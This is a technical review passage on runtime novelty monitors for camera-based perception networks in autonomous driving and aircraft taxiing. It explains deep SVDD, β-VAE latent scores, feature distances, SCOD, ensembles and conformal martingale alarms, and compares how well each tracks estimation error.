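An autoencoder learns to copy images, and its use as a monitor is a by-product. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed training a network for novelty detection directly. Their method, deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), trains a network φ to map all training images close to a fixed point c, by minimising

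(1/n) · Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) · Σ ‖W‖²

where n is the number of training images. The second sum runs over the network's weight matrices W and keeps the weights small, to a degree set by λ. The novelty score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, s = ‖φ(x) − c‖². If c is (1, 1), a familiar image that lands at (1.1, 0.9) scores 0.02, and an unfamiliar one that lands at (1.6, 0.2) scores 1.

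The network can bring varied images close together by learning features they share. But it can also achieve a perfect result by producing the same output for every image. Suppose a layer computes σ(Wz + b), where z is its input, b is a constant called the bias and σ is the activation function. If training sets W to zero, the layer outputs σ(b) for every image, and the later layers can map this constant to exactly c. All distances are then zero, even for unfamiliar images, so the monitor is useless. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse.

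Ruff and colleagues proved that deep SVDD training can collapse, so that the network maps every image to the centre c, in three ways, and they gave a remedy for each. If training can move c, it can set all weights to zero and move c to the resulting output, so engineers should fix c in advance. Ruff and colleagues started the network with the encoder weights of a trained autoencoder, and fixed c at its average output on training images before deep SVDD training began. Engineers should also remove the bias terms. They should avoid activations that level off at a nonzero value, because a very large weight can hold such a unit at its limit for every image, which makes it act like a bias.

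*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) points out a drawback of these precautions, which is that a network without biases may learn poorer features. It proposes either injecting noise during training or adding a classification task with meaningful labels. Taxiing datasets already contain suitable labels, since each image comes with a position. Even so, *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists collapse first among the method's weaknesses. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes another weakness, which is that the sphere around c can contain large regions with no training images. An unfamiliar image that lands in one of them gets a low score.

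Deep SVDD had only a small advantage over autoencoders in some of the original tests. On photographs of stop signs, some altered by an attack, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the autoencoder. When Ruff and colleagues trained it on one category of small photographs and tested it against nine others, its AUROC ranged from 0.51 for birds to 0.76 for ships. Simpler methods did better on three of the ten categories, apparently those whose images share a strong overall layout. Truck photographs, for example, have road below and sky above, much like runway images.

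Cai and Koutsoukos tested deep SVDD alongside their variational autoencoder in the emergency-braking experiment described earlier. With each of six settings, deep SVDD raised an alarm in all 92 episodes of heavier rain, on average 0.6 to 1 second after the rain passed the training limit, and gave at most two false alarms in the 108 familiar episodes. The autoencoder did about as well. The deep SVDD network used exponential linear units, which level off at −1, so a collapse was possible by Ruff and colleagues' criterion. Evidently none occurred, because the score rose with the rain.

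Deep SVDD took about 2 milliseconds per image, while the autoencoder took 19 to 75 milliseconds because it made 5 to 20 copies. The simulator delivered an image every 50 milliseconds, so the 20-copy version could not have kept up.

### Latent variables for rain and brightness

Neither kind of score shows what is unusual about an image. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, mostly at Vanderbilt University, tried to add this information in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). They used a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder whose training loss multiplies the divergence term by a number β. When β is above 1, training pushes the latent code harder toward the standard normal distribution. This tends to concentrate image information in a few latent variables and can make individual variables respond mainly to one condition, such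 as rain.

The monitor discards the decoder and computes its score from the latent code alone:

s = (1/L) · Σ KL[q(zₗ|x) ‖ N(0,1)]

where the sum runs over L selected latent variables and N(0,1) is the standard bell curve. By the formula given earlier for the divergence, a variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 contributes nothing, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 contributes about 2.3.

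To select the variables, Ramakrishna and colleagues grouped training scenes that differed mainly in rain and others that differed mainly in brightness. They measured how much each variable's divergence changed from one image to the next, averaged this over each scene, and kept the variables whose averages varied most between scenes. They kept five of the 30 latent variables for the general score. They also used the variable most sensitive to rain as a separate rain indicator and the one most sensitive to brightness as a brightness indicator.

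The test took place in the CARLA simulator, where a network called DAVE-II steered a car directly from camera images. The training set contained 6,000 images with rain and brightness between 0 and 50%. The researchers trained the β-VAE on 4,000 of them and used the other 2,000 to calibrate the alarm. In the test scenes, rain, brightness or both jumped to 60% or more after two seconds, or the car entered an unfamiliar road. When the monitor raised an alarm, the simulator's autopilot took control.

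The general score had an F1 of 97%, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with 100% being perfect. Monitors that used all 30 or 40 variables of other autoencoders reached 69 to 90% and took about five times as long. The rain indicator rose in heavy rain, the brightness indicator rose in bright light, and both rose when the two conditions changed together. On the unfamiliar road, the general score rose but neither indicator passed its threshold, which correctly suggested that something other than rain or brightness had changed.

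The separation between the conditions was weak, however. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose β = 1.4 by maximising the mutual information gap, which would be 1 if one variable held all the information about a condition and the next best held none. The highest value they found was 0.0018. The brightness variable was also the second most sensitive to rain. The indicators worked in scenes with large, sudden changes, but with such weak separation there is little reason to expect them to work as well when rain and light change gradually and together, as they do in real weather.

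On a single processor core, the β-VAE was slower than the alternatives but used less memory.

| Monitor | Average delay (images) | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, five variables | 12.6 | 74 ms | 2.5 GB |
| Deep SVDD | 11 | 41 ms | 3.2 GB |
| VAE reconstruction | 13 | 53 ms | 3.6 GB |

The β-VAE's delay of 12.6 images lasted about one second, because the simulator delivered 13 images per second. The slow test car moved half a metre in that time, while an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would cover about 5 m. At one image per second, as in the small TaxiNet studies, the same delay would last 12.6 seconds. That would be too long, because a constant 2 m bias takes the aircraft past its limit in about nine seconds.

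Ramakrishna and colleagues showed separately that rain at 60% led the steering network into a crash, so in that case the novelty was dangerous. But their F1 score measures how well the monitor detects unfamiliar conditions, not steering errors. Their second test, on real street photographs from the nuImages dataset, shows the difference. They trained on streets with both traffic and pedestrians and treated streets missing either one as OOD, though a lack of pedestrians is little reason to stop the car. The monitor flagged 65 of 70 such images.

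The autopilot was also an unusually good fallback, because it used the simulator's own data about the road.

### Distance to the training features

A monitor can also use the features that the perception network already computes. Before operation, engineers run the training images through the network and record the features from one layer, usually near the end. A new image's score is the distance between its features and the recorded ones.

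The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √[(φ − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ − μ)]

where φ is the new image's feature vector, μ the average over the training images and C their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each one's deviation by its usual spread. A deviation of 0.5 then adds little for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but counts as five standard deviations for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) gives this formula for the training set as a whole, so it does not need classes and would work for a network like TaxiNet. If some features are redundant, C has no inverse. The paper avoids this by first projecting the features onto the main directions in which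 they vary.

The formula fits best when the training features follow a single normal distribution. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that classifiers often violate this assumption, which makes detection quality vary greatly between networks. In tests on 44 models, scaling every feature vector to the same length consistently improved the results. A taxiing network could also violate the assumption because its features may follow a curve as the aircraft moves from one side of the runway to the other. The average of those features can then lie where there are no training examples.

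A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the closest training image, or the average distance to the closest few. Cai and Koutsoukos rejected it because the monitor would have to store the training data. That is a strong objection if the monitor stores images, but features take up much less space. The 30,000 training images for Sharma and colleagues' TaxiNet take up about 7 GB uncompressed, while the features of those images from the last layer of a ResNet18, at 512 numbers per image, take up about 60 MB.

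Most tests of these distances use classifiers, and there appear to be no results for taxiing networks. The closest work on driving is *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* by Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), who scored inputs to several networks, including two for steering. They estimated the density of training features around the new image's features and used its negative logarithm as the score. They restricted their nearest-neighbour score to classifiers, arguing that without class boundaries, a long distance to one training image does not show that an input is surprising. They aimed to choose inputs for testing and retraining, not to raise alarms during driving.

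*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) tested a monitor on images from X-Plane, the simulator used in the TaxiNet studies. Instead of computing a distance, it passed 100,352 features per image from a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, to a small network that learned to guess which of two images came first. Such a network can do better than chance only if conditions are changing, and the paper used it to detect a shift in brightness.

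Feature distance is also limited as a measure of error. TaxiNet's last layer estimates CTE and HE as two weighted sums of its features. With 512 features, there are 510 independent directions in which the features can move without changing either estimate. The Mahalanobis distance includes movement in all 512 directions, so it can increase even when neither estimate changes.

### Which weights the training images determined

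Sharma and colleagues' method, Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection (SCOD), measures how much a network's estimate for an image would vary across different sets of weights that fit the training data equally well. It does not require training a second network. Many sets of weights would fit TaxiNet's training data because the network has over 11 million weights and only 30,000 training images. On familiar images, all these sets give nearly the same estimate. If they give very different estimates for a new image, the training data did not determine the answer, and the estimate depends partly on chance.

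Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the two estimates with respect to every weight, for image x. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, the estimates change by about J(x)·Δw. The squared size of this change is Δwᵀ F(x) Δw, where

F(x) = J(x)ᵀ J(x)

is the Fisher information matrix for a network trained on squared error, if both outputs have a variance of 1. Averaging F(x) over all M training images gives the dataset Fisher matrix F_D. In some directions of weight space F_D is large, so moving the weights that way would spoil the estimates on the training images. The training data therefore pinned these directions down. In directions where F_D is zero, the weights could change without affecting any training estimate.

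SCOD describes the remaining freedom as a bell curve around the trained weights, with covariance matrix

Σ = ½ · [M·F_D + I/(2ε²)]⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and ε sets how far the undetermined weights may vary. The novelty score is the average squared change in the estimates when the weights vary according to this curve:

s(x) = Tr(F(x)Σ)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The calculation does not require the true CTE and HE, even for the training images.

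For a network with one output, J(x) is a single gradient, which lists how strongly each weight affects the estimate for this image. The score is low if this gradient is a combination of gradients common in training, and high if much of it points in a direction that no training gradient shares.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network estimates the CTE as w₁a + w₂b, where a is the position of the centreline in the image and b the strength of a shadow across the runway. The gradient for an image is simply (a, b). The training set consists of 100 morning images without shadow, half with a = 1 and half with a = −1, and b is always 0. The dataset Fisher matrix then has 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With ε = 1, the variance left to w₁ is 1/201, or about 0.005, and the variance left to w₂ is 1. The score is

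s = a²/201 + b².

A familiar image with a = 1 and b = 0 scores 0.005. An afternoon image with a = 1 and b = 0.5 scores 0.255, about 50 times as much. The line is in the same place in both images, but the second estimate uses a weight that the training data did not determine.

The score measures how large the error in the estimate could plausibly be, not whether the estimate is wrong. Suppose the shadow is unrelated to the aircraft's true position, so w₂ should be zero. If w₂ happens to be 0.2 after training, the shadow shifts the estimate by 10 cm, which is harmless, but if w₂ happens to be 4, the shift is 2 m, which is a perception fault. The score is 0.255 in both cases.

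The score can also stay low when an image is extreme. If the line is three times as far over as in any training image, so that a = 3 and b = 0, the score is only 0.045. This is reasonable if the relation between a and the CTE remains linear that far out, which the score does not measure. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so an extreme position may also produce new gradient directions.

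### From two weights to eleven million

For TaxiNet, F_D would have about 125 trillion entries and fill roughly 500 terabytes. SCOD avoids storing it by keeping only its most important directions. It writes F(x) as L·Lᵀ, where L has one column for each output, and F_D as U·diag(λ)·Uᵀ, where the columns of U are directions in weight space and each λ shows how firmly the data determined that direction. The score then becomes

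s(x) = ε²‖L‖² − ε²‖D·UᵀL‖²

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries √[λ/(λ + 1/(2Mε²))], close to 1 for well-determined directions and close to 0 for the rest. The first term is the squared length of the gradients and the second the part that lies in familiar directions. In the two-weight example, U is the single direction (1, 0), and the afternoon image scores 1.25 − 0.995 = 0.255, as before.

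The program keeps only the k directions with the largest λ. Leaving out the others makes the second term smaller, so the approximation can only overestimate the score. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, though it may cause false alarms. Sharma and colleagues kept seven directions for the full TaxiNet.

The method finds these directions without building F_D by sketching, the step it is named after. The program multiplies each training image's Fisher matrix by two random matrices to get a much smaller summary, then adds up the summaries. Because multiplication is linear, this gives the same result as adding up the full Fisher matrices and summarizing the total, so the program can discard each image after processing it. A standard algorithm then recovers the main directions from the summed summaries. For k directions, the random matrices need about 6k + 4 rows in total, or 46 for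 TaxiNet. One pass over the 30,000 images took under half an hour.

During operation, the monitor computes the gradients with one backward pass through the network for each output, then multiplies them by U. Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with Kronecker-factored Laplace, a related method that also places a bell curve around the weights. That method draws 30 sets of weights and runs the network with each, whereas SCOD calculates the average change directly.

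Sharma and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the last layers, because early layers detect edges and textures common to most images. For TaxiNet they used the last 15% of the layers, which freed enough memory to keep 20 directions. This version was faster and detected unfamiliar images slightly better. The best number of layers depends on the kind of novelty the aircraft will meet, which engineers don't know when they have to choose. In tests with an image classifier, the final layer alone worked best for new categories from the same dataset, but an intermediate number of layers worked better for images from other datasets.

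When SCOD uses only the final layer's gradients, its score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to each weight is the feature it multiplies, so the gradient is the list of features. The score is then a similar distance, measured from zero instead of from the average, so it also rises when features change in ways that don't affect the estimates. Gradients from earlier layers are more selective because backpropagation multiplies them by the later weights, so they shrink towards zero when those weights give a feature little influence.

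### Disagreement among several networks

A deep ensemble (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) tests the same idea by training several networks. Sharma and colleagues trained five copies of each network on the same data from different random starting weights. Their score was the variance of the five estimates, summed over the outputs. If the five estimates of the aircraft's position are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m, the variance is 0.004 m². If a shadow changes them to −0.5, 0.2, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.4 m, the average is still 1.0 m but the variance is 1.13 m².

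The sum depends on the units of position and heading. The TaxiNet of Sharma and colleagues outputs heading in radians, and a spread of 2.5° is 0.044 radians. Without rescaling, this spread would add no more to the score than a spread of 4.4 cm in position, although a heading error of 2.5° is enough to move the aircraft 1.5 m off the centreline. SCOD has the same problem if it gives both outputs equal variance.

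An ensemble is simple and does not rely on an approximation around one set of weights. But engineers have to train five networks, and the aircraft has to store all five and run them on every image. Engineers also need the training images and labels to build an ensemble around a finished network. SCOD needs the training images but not the labels, and it leaves the original network unchanged.

The ensemble's blind spot follows from a simple identity. If p is the true position, pₖ the estimate of network k, and p̄ the average of the K estimates, then

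(1/K) · Σ (pₖ − p)² = (1/K) · Σ (pₖ − p̄)² + (p̄ − p)².

The left side is the networks' average squared error. Of the two terms on the right, the monitor can compute only the first, which is the networks' disagreement. The second is the error they share. For example, if five networks all place the aircraft 2 m too far left, their disagreement is zero.

All five networks are likely to make the same error when its cause lies in the training data or the camera, because they share both. If every training image with a shadow showed the aircraft left of the centreline, all five could learn to treat the shadow as a sign of being on the left. A camera knocked sideways would also mislead them all in the same way. SCOD would probably miss both faults, because it measures how firmly the training data determined an estimate, and in both cases the data would have determined a wrong estimate.

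## Turning a stream of scores into an alarm

A novelty score describes one image, but a camera delivers many images per second, so even a strict threshold produces frequent false alarms. Suppose that 1% of familiar images score above the threshold. At 20 frames per second, this gives one false alarm every five seconds on average, or 120 in a ten-minute taxi. A car making a seven-second emergency stop processes 140 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the stop would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76%. Successive frames are similar, however, so false alarms cluster. This lowers the share of runs with an alarm but leaves the average rate unchanged.

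Raising the threshold is a poor remedy on its own. For one false alarm in ten hours, engineers would need a threshold that only one familiar frame in 720,000 exceeds. Finding that threshold would take more than 720,000 images, and moderately unfamiliar images would probably never reach it. Cai and Koutsoukos instead looked for runs of scores that are each somewhat unusual. Their 2020 method sets aside some familiar images for comparison, turns each new score into a p-value, combines several p-values into one number and keeps a running total of that number.

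### From a score to a p-value

The images set aside form the calibration set. The autoencoder or deep SVDD network must not train on them, because it would then score them lower than fresh images from the same conditions. In the braking experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos trained on 8,160 images and calibrated on 2,040. After training, the program scores every calibration image and stores the scores in sorted order.

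During driving, the p-value of a new image with score s is

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ s) / n

where n is the number of calibration images. If 20 of the 2,040 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is about 0.01. A small p-value therefore means an unusual image, whatever units the score has.

The p-value has a known distribution if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 2,041 scores, so about 1% of familiar images get a p-value below 0.01 and about 5% get one below 0.05. This holds for any score and any kind of image, which is the main attraction of conformal calibration.

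The formula gives p = 0 when the new score exceeds every calibration score, and the next step would divide by zero. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) adds 1 to both the count and n, which avoids this and makes the error rate exact.

### Betting against familiar data

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's capital in a fair game. Here the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. After each p-value, the program multiplies the capital by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 5 for a p-value of 0.01, 1 for 0.25 and about 0.7 for 0.5. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1, so the game is fair. The capital is likely to become large only if small p-values keep coming.

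The best ε depends on how small the p-values turn out to be, which nobody knows in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore average over all values of ε, which gives the simple mixture martingale

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ εpᵢ^(ε−1) dε

where the product runs over N p-values. For ten p-values of 0.5, this becomes ∫₀¹ ε¹⁰ · 2^(10(1−ε)) dε, or about 0.2. For ten p-values of 0.01, it becomes ∫₀¹ ε¹⁰ · 10^(20(1−ε)) dε, or about 2 × 10⁸. A single 0.01 among nine values of 0.5 gives only about 0.4, so one odd frame hardly matters.

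Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, explain that for a valid martingale, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. But the capital shrinks on familiar data. If it falls to a millionth of its starting value during a long uneventful taxi, it has to recover that loss before the monitor can raise an alarm.

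### Adding up the evidence

Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this problem by computing a fresh martingale Mₜ for every frame and accumulating the results with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold τ. Each step subtracts the constant δ from the sum, and the maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a long stretch of familiar inputs does not delay a later alarm. The published formula adds Mₜ, but the experiments used log Mₜ because Mₜ became extremely large.

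One of their settings used ten p-values per frame, δ = 6 and τ = 156. With natural logarithms, ten p-values of 0.5 give log M ≈ −1.6, so the sum stays at zero. Ten p-values of 0.01 give log M ≈ 19 and add 13 to the sum. Twelve such frames in a row, or 0.6 seconds of video, raise an alarm. After a single such frame, the sum is back at zero two frames later.

Vovk and colleagues use a different CUSUM, which runs one martingale over the whole stream and raises an alarm when its value reaches c times its value at any earlier moment. On exchangeable data, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations, so guaranteeing an average of at least ten hours at 20 frames per second requires c = 720,000. The sum used by Cai and Koutsoukos has no such bound, and they chose δ and τ by searching for values that gave a short delay.

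### Ten copies of one image, or ten images in a row

The martingale needs several p-values for each decision, which Cai and Koutsoukos obtain in two ways. With a variational autoencoder, the monitor computes a p-value for each of the N copies of the current image. Deep SVDD gives only one score per image, so the monitor uses the p-values of the last N frames. Neither method satisfies the exchangeability assumption.

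In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos stated that the copies' p-values were independent and uniformly distributed. They withdrew this claim in the extended journal version, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022), because the copies all come from the current image and do not follow the same distribution as the calibration data.

If all ten copies of an image had the same p-value, the monitor would in effect count one observation ten times. M would then exceed 100 whenever that p-value was below about 0.083, which would happen for about 8% of familiar images. With ten independent p-values, M would exceed 100 for at most 1% of familiar images.

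Successive frames depend on each other because the scene changes little in a twentieth of a second. The 2020 paper assumed that random noise accounts for most of the differences within a short window. In 2022, the researchers measured the correlation between scores over time and chose windows long enough for its average to fall below 0.1, which took about ten frames in the braking experiment. A longer window lowers the average correlation, but neighbouring frames are still alike. If a speed-limit sign makes one frame unusual, it probably makes the next few unusual too. Both papers accept that these p-values may not be independent and use the martingale as a practical way to find clusters of small values.

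Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured the effect of such dependence on the same type of martingale. They used forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and road traffic instead of images, and set the threshold to allow false alarms in at most 5% of runs. On artificial exchangeable data, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. On unaltered real data, all 135 runs did, although the bound would have allowed only about seven. Some of these alarms may reflect real changes in the data, but the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs of a test where the data did not drift and the scores came from a forecasting system that kept adjusting itself. Camera frames may behave better or worse than these forecasts, but the experiment shows that the theoretical false-alarm rate can be badly wrong on dependent data.

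Engineers can restore independence by using less data from each run. Kaur and colleagues calibrate on one randomly chosen stretch of video from each recorded drive. In one experiment, this left only 14 calibration scores, and the monitor's false alarm rate was far below the set limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on complete successful runs, so the bound applies to whole runs instead of frames. A bound on whole runs would be more useful for taxiing, but guaranteeing a false alarm in at most 1% of taxi runs would require at least 99 recorded runs for calibration.

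Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, tested a martingale on taxiing images from X-Plane, using one random image from each run. A small network predicted which of two images was more recent. Each correct prediction multiplied the martingale's value by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 took at least 13 correct predictions. When day gradually turned to night, the monitor raised an alarm after 14 runs on average. A conformal martingale using distances between images took 161 runs and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. Without any change, the new monitor raised two false alarms in 300 trials, within its 1% limit.

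Luo and colleagues also tested their monitor on a camera whose angle had shifted, a fault that an autoencoder could easily miss. The monitor detected the fault in all 100 trials, after about 22 runs on average. Such a monitor can warn an operator that a fleet needs attention, but it cannot stop an aircraft during the run in which the fault appears, and Luo and colleagues state that they did not design it to do so.

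### Braking in the rain

The braking experiment described earlier tested the whole method. The car started about 100 m from a stationary car and had to stop 1 to 3 m behind it. The rain began to get heavier within the first 1.5 seconds and stopped getting heavier after 4.5 to 5.5 seconds. The 2022 paper repeated the test with saliency maps added to both monitors. The ranges below cover six settings for each monitor.

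| Monitor | False alarms in 108 familiar episodes | Misses in 92 rainy episodes | Average delay (frames) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0 to 2 | 0 | 17.6 to 19.8 | 15 to 65 ms |
| VAE with saliency map | 0 to 1 | 0 | 21.1 to 24.0 | 20 to 71 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 0 to 2 | 0 | 12.0 to 17.8 | 2 ms |
| Deep SVDD with saliency map | 0 to 2 | 0 | 13.3 to 18.1 | 4 ms |

Twenty frames last one second. When the researchers tuned the settings to produce no false alarms, the monitors missed at most two of the 92 rainy episodes. A miss here is again defined by the rain level, not by the distance error.

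Accumulating scores over time helped the VAE a lot. Without CUSUM, the martingale values of familiar and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%, so any single threshold would have caused many errors. Part of this overlap came from frames just after the rain passed the limit, which look almost the same as familiar ones. Accumulation helps less when the score separates the cases poorly. In *TRIM* (2026), which monitors networks that locate objects in three dimensions, combining eight frames instead of using one lowered the false alarm rate only from 83% to 77%, at a threshold that caught 95% of the errors.

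The low false-alarm counts come from little driving. If each episode lasted about seven seconds, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos plot, the 108 familiar episodes total under 13 minutes. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every four minutes, or two to three in a ten-minute taxi. The researchers also seem to have chosen δ and τ using the same episodes they report results for, which would make those results better than they would be on new episodes.

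### Altered roads and real roads

The second simulated test used a network trained on 14 hours of human driving to turn images directly into steering, throttle and braking commands. The monitors were trained on 506 ordinary images and calibrated on 127. The researchers then altered the road's appearance to manipulate the network's input. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 altered episodes, including the 36 that did not end in a crash. The papers plot an unaltered episode in which the evidence stayed low, but they give no false-alarm count for unaltered driving.

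The 2022 paper added a test on real video from a Ford dataset. A network estimated the change in the car's heading from each image, at seven images per second. The training data came from one cloudy drive on freeways and bridges, and the unfamiliar data came from sunny residential streets. In 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar episodes of 20 seconds each, no monitor raised a false alarm, and none missed more than one unfamiliar episode at any setting. The average delay was between 1.4 and 2.3 seconds.

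This test was easy, because the weather and the type of road changed together. The calibration was also flawed. The researchers shuffled the images of one drive before dividing them into training and calibration sets, so many calibration images were nearly identical to training images. An autoencoder may reproduce such images better than images from a new drive in the same weather. The p-values for the new drive would then be too small, causing more false alarms.

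The research group also tried a related monitor on airport images from Boeing. Koutsoukos reports in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that the monitor, trained on aeroplanes and ground vehicles, detected people as novel with an AUROC of about 0.85. The images were separate labelled frames, so the test did not accumulate scores over time, and its result does not apply directly to position estimates.

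Kaur and colleagues independently tested the 2020 VAE monitor and found much weaker results. They trained on clear daytime driving in CARLA and used image-editing software to gradually add weather or darkness. The VAE monitor's AUROC was 0.52 for fog, 0.53 for snow and 0.51 for night, all close to chance. Their own method, which uses the order of frames in a short video, scored between 0.967 and 0.997. Fog and darkness remove detail, which may have made the images easier for the VAE to reproduce, but this would not explain the snow result. The VAE monitor also raised far fewer false alarms than its set rate allowed, so a low false-alarm count alone is weak evidence of a monitor's quality.

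They also simulated a camera that froze and kept sending the same image. The VAE monitor and the β-VAE monitor of Ramakrishna and colleagues both performed poorly, since they score each frame separately and the frozen image is familiar. On a runway, the controller would keep steering based on an old position while every p-value could look normal.

### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits how often a familiar image gets a small p-value. It holds for one new image that is exchangeable with the calibration set, and only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. Kaur and colleagues point out that extending the proof to a whole sequence would require a new calibration set for every image. The guarantee therefore does not cover the CUSUM alarms in the Vanderbilt experiments, whose false-alarm rates come from measurement.

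The guarantee also does not limit how many novel images the monitor misses. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, its p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and exactly the promised share of familiar images would fall below any threshold. The guarantee would hold, but the monitor would flag novel images no more often than familiar ones.

The calculation does not use the estimation error, so the guarantee cannot bound it. The guarantee can even limit fault detection under familiar conditions. If a taxiing network makes a perception fault on 5% of familiar frames, a monitor that flags at most 1% of familiar frames must miss at least four fifths of the faulty ones. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge in their 2020 conclusion that unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily cause large errors, and they leave open whether a monitor can identify the inputs that do. A bound on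 missed faults requires calibration on examples of faults, which their method does not use.

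## How closely the scores followed the size of the error

To find out whether a score is related to the estimation error, researchers have to compare the two on images where they know the true position. Most of the tests described so far labelled images by weather, brightness or place instead.

### What a test can measure

A score may separate changed conditions from familiar ones, separate images with perception faults from images without them, or rise steadily with the error. Evidence for one ability is often taken as evidence for the others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions. In their experiments on standard image datasets, ranking monitors by how well they detected OOD images did not identify the best monitor for detecting errors.

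Suppose a test contains 100 morning frames with low scores and small errors, and 100 evening frames that all score high. The network makes a perception fault on 20 of the evening frames. The scores separate evening from morning with a perfect AUROC of 1. A threshold between the two groups catches all 20 faults, but 80 of its 100 alarms are for frames without a fault.

The AUROC for detecting faults can also mislead, because a large number of easy images can raise it. If the scores of the evening frames are unrelated to their errors, a faulty frame still outscores all 100 morning frames and, on average, half of the 80 harmless evening frames. The AUROC is then 140/180, or about 0.78. With 900 morning frames instead of 100, it rises to 940/980, or about 0.96, although the score is no better at separating faulty evening frames from harmless ones.

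A score can also detect faults perfectly even if it doesn't always rise with the error. Suppose four images have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 2 and 4 m and scores of 2, 1, 9 and 8. Any threshold between 2 and 8 separates the two small errors from the two large ones, but within each of those pairs, the image with the smaller error has the higher score. This matters if the aircraft is supposed to slow down for a moderate error and stop for a large one.

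Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It is 0.6 in this example. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) advises against using it and found the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) more robust. To compute AUSE, researchers remove images one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and plot the average error of the rest. They plot a second curve by removing the images with the largest errors first, then take the area between the two curves. The area is zero if the score puts the images in the same order as the error. In the example, removing the highest-scoring image leaves an average error of 1.43 m, while removing the image with the largest error leaves 0.77 m.

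### Detecting cloud, afternoon and evening

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD, their weight-gradient score, on a TaxiNet network trained on images from clear mornings. They labeled images as OOD if the conditions had changed to cloudy weather, afternoon or evening. The times below are per image on a desktop computer with a graphics processor.

| Method | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD, whole network | 0.995 | 18.1 ms |
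| SCOD, last layers only | 1.000 | 7.3 ms |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 1.000 | 30.8 ms |
| Local ensembles | 0.842 | 13.9 ms |
| Kronecker-factored (KFAC) Laplace | 0.994 | 106.8 ms |
| Same score for every image | 0.500 | 2.1 ms |

Local ensembles use a single network, despite their name. Like SCOD, they identify directions in weight space that the training data left undetermined, but they do this using the curvature of the training loss, estimated on small random batches of images. Sharma and colleagues think these batches gave a poorer estimate than SCOD's sketch of the whole training set.

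The constant score in the last row requires almost no computation, so 2.1 ms is roughly the time TaxiNet itself needs. The last-layer version of SCOD adds about 5 ms. All the methods would be fast enough for one image per second on this computer, but KFAC Laplace would be too slow for 20. It also needed tuning, because its default settings often made the calculation fail.

The paper gives the size of TaxiNet's training set as 50,000 images in the main text and 30,000 in the appendix. The discrepancy is unlikely to change the comparison, since all the methods used the same training data, but it makes the experiment harder to repeat.

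Two methods scored 1.000 and two more scored above 0.99, so the test was too easy to rank the best methods. It also doesn't show how many of the unfamiliar images had large errors. In tests by Fremont and colleagues, a different version of TaxiNet did better under dark cloud than under a clear sky at 2 p.m. For that version, a monitor that treated all cloud as dangerous would have raised alarms under the dark cloud, where TaxiNet did better.

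### Labelling images by the network's own error

An appendix to the same paper tests SCOD against the network's error. Sharma and colleagues collected images from the morning and afternoon of a clear day and again used a network trained only on morning images. They counted an image as OOD if the network's error was more than 0.5 in Mahalanobis distance, and as familiar otherwise. All the images were brightly lit, and the main difference was that some shadows appeared in the afternoon.

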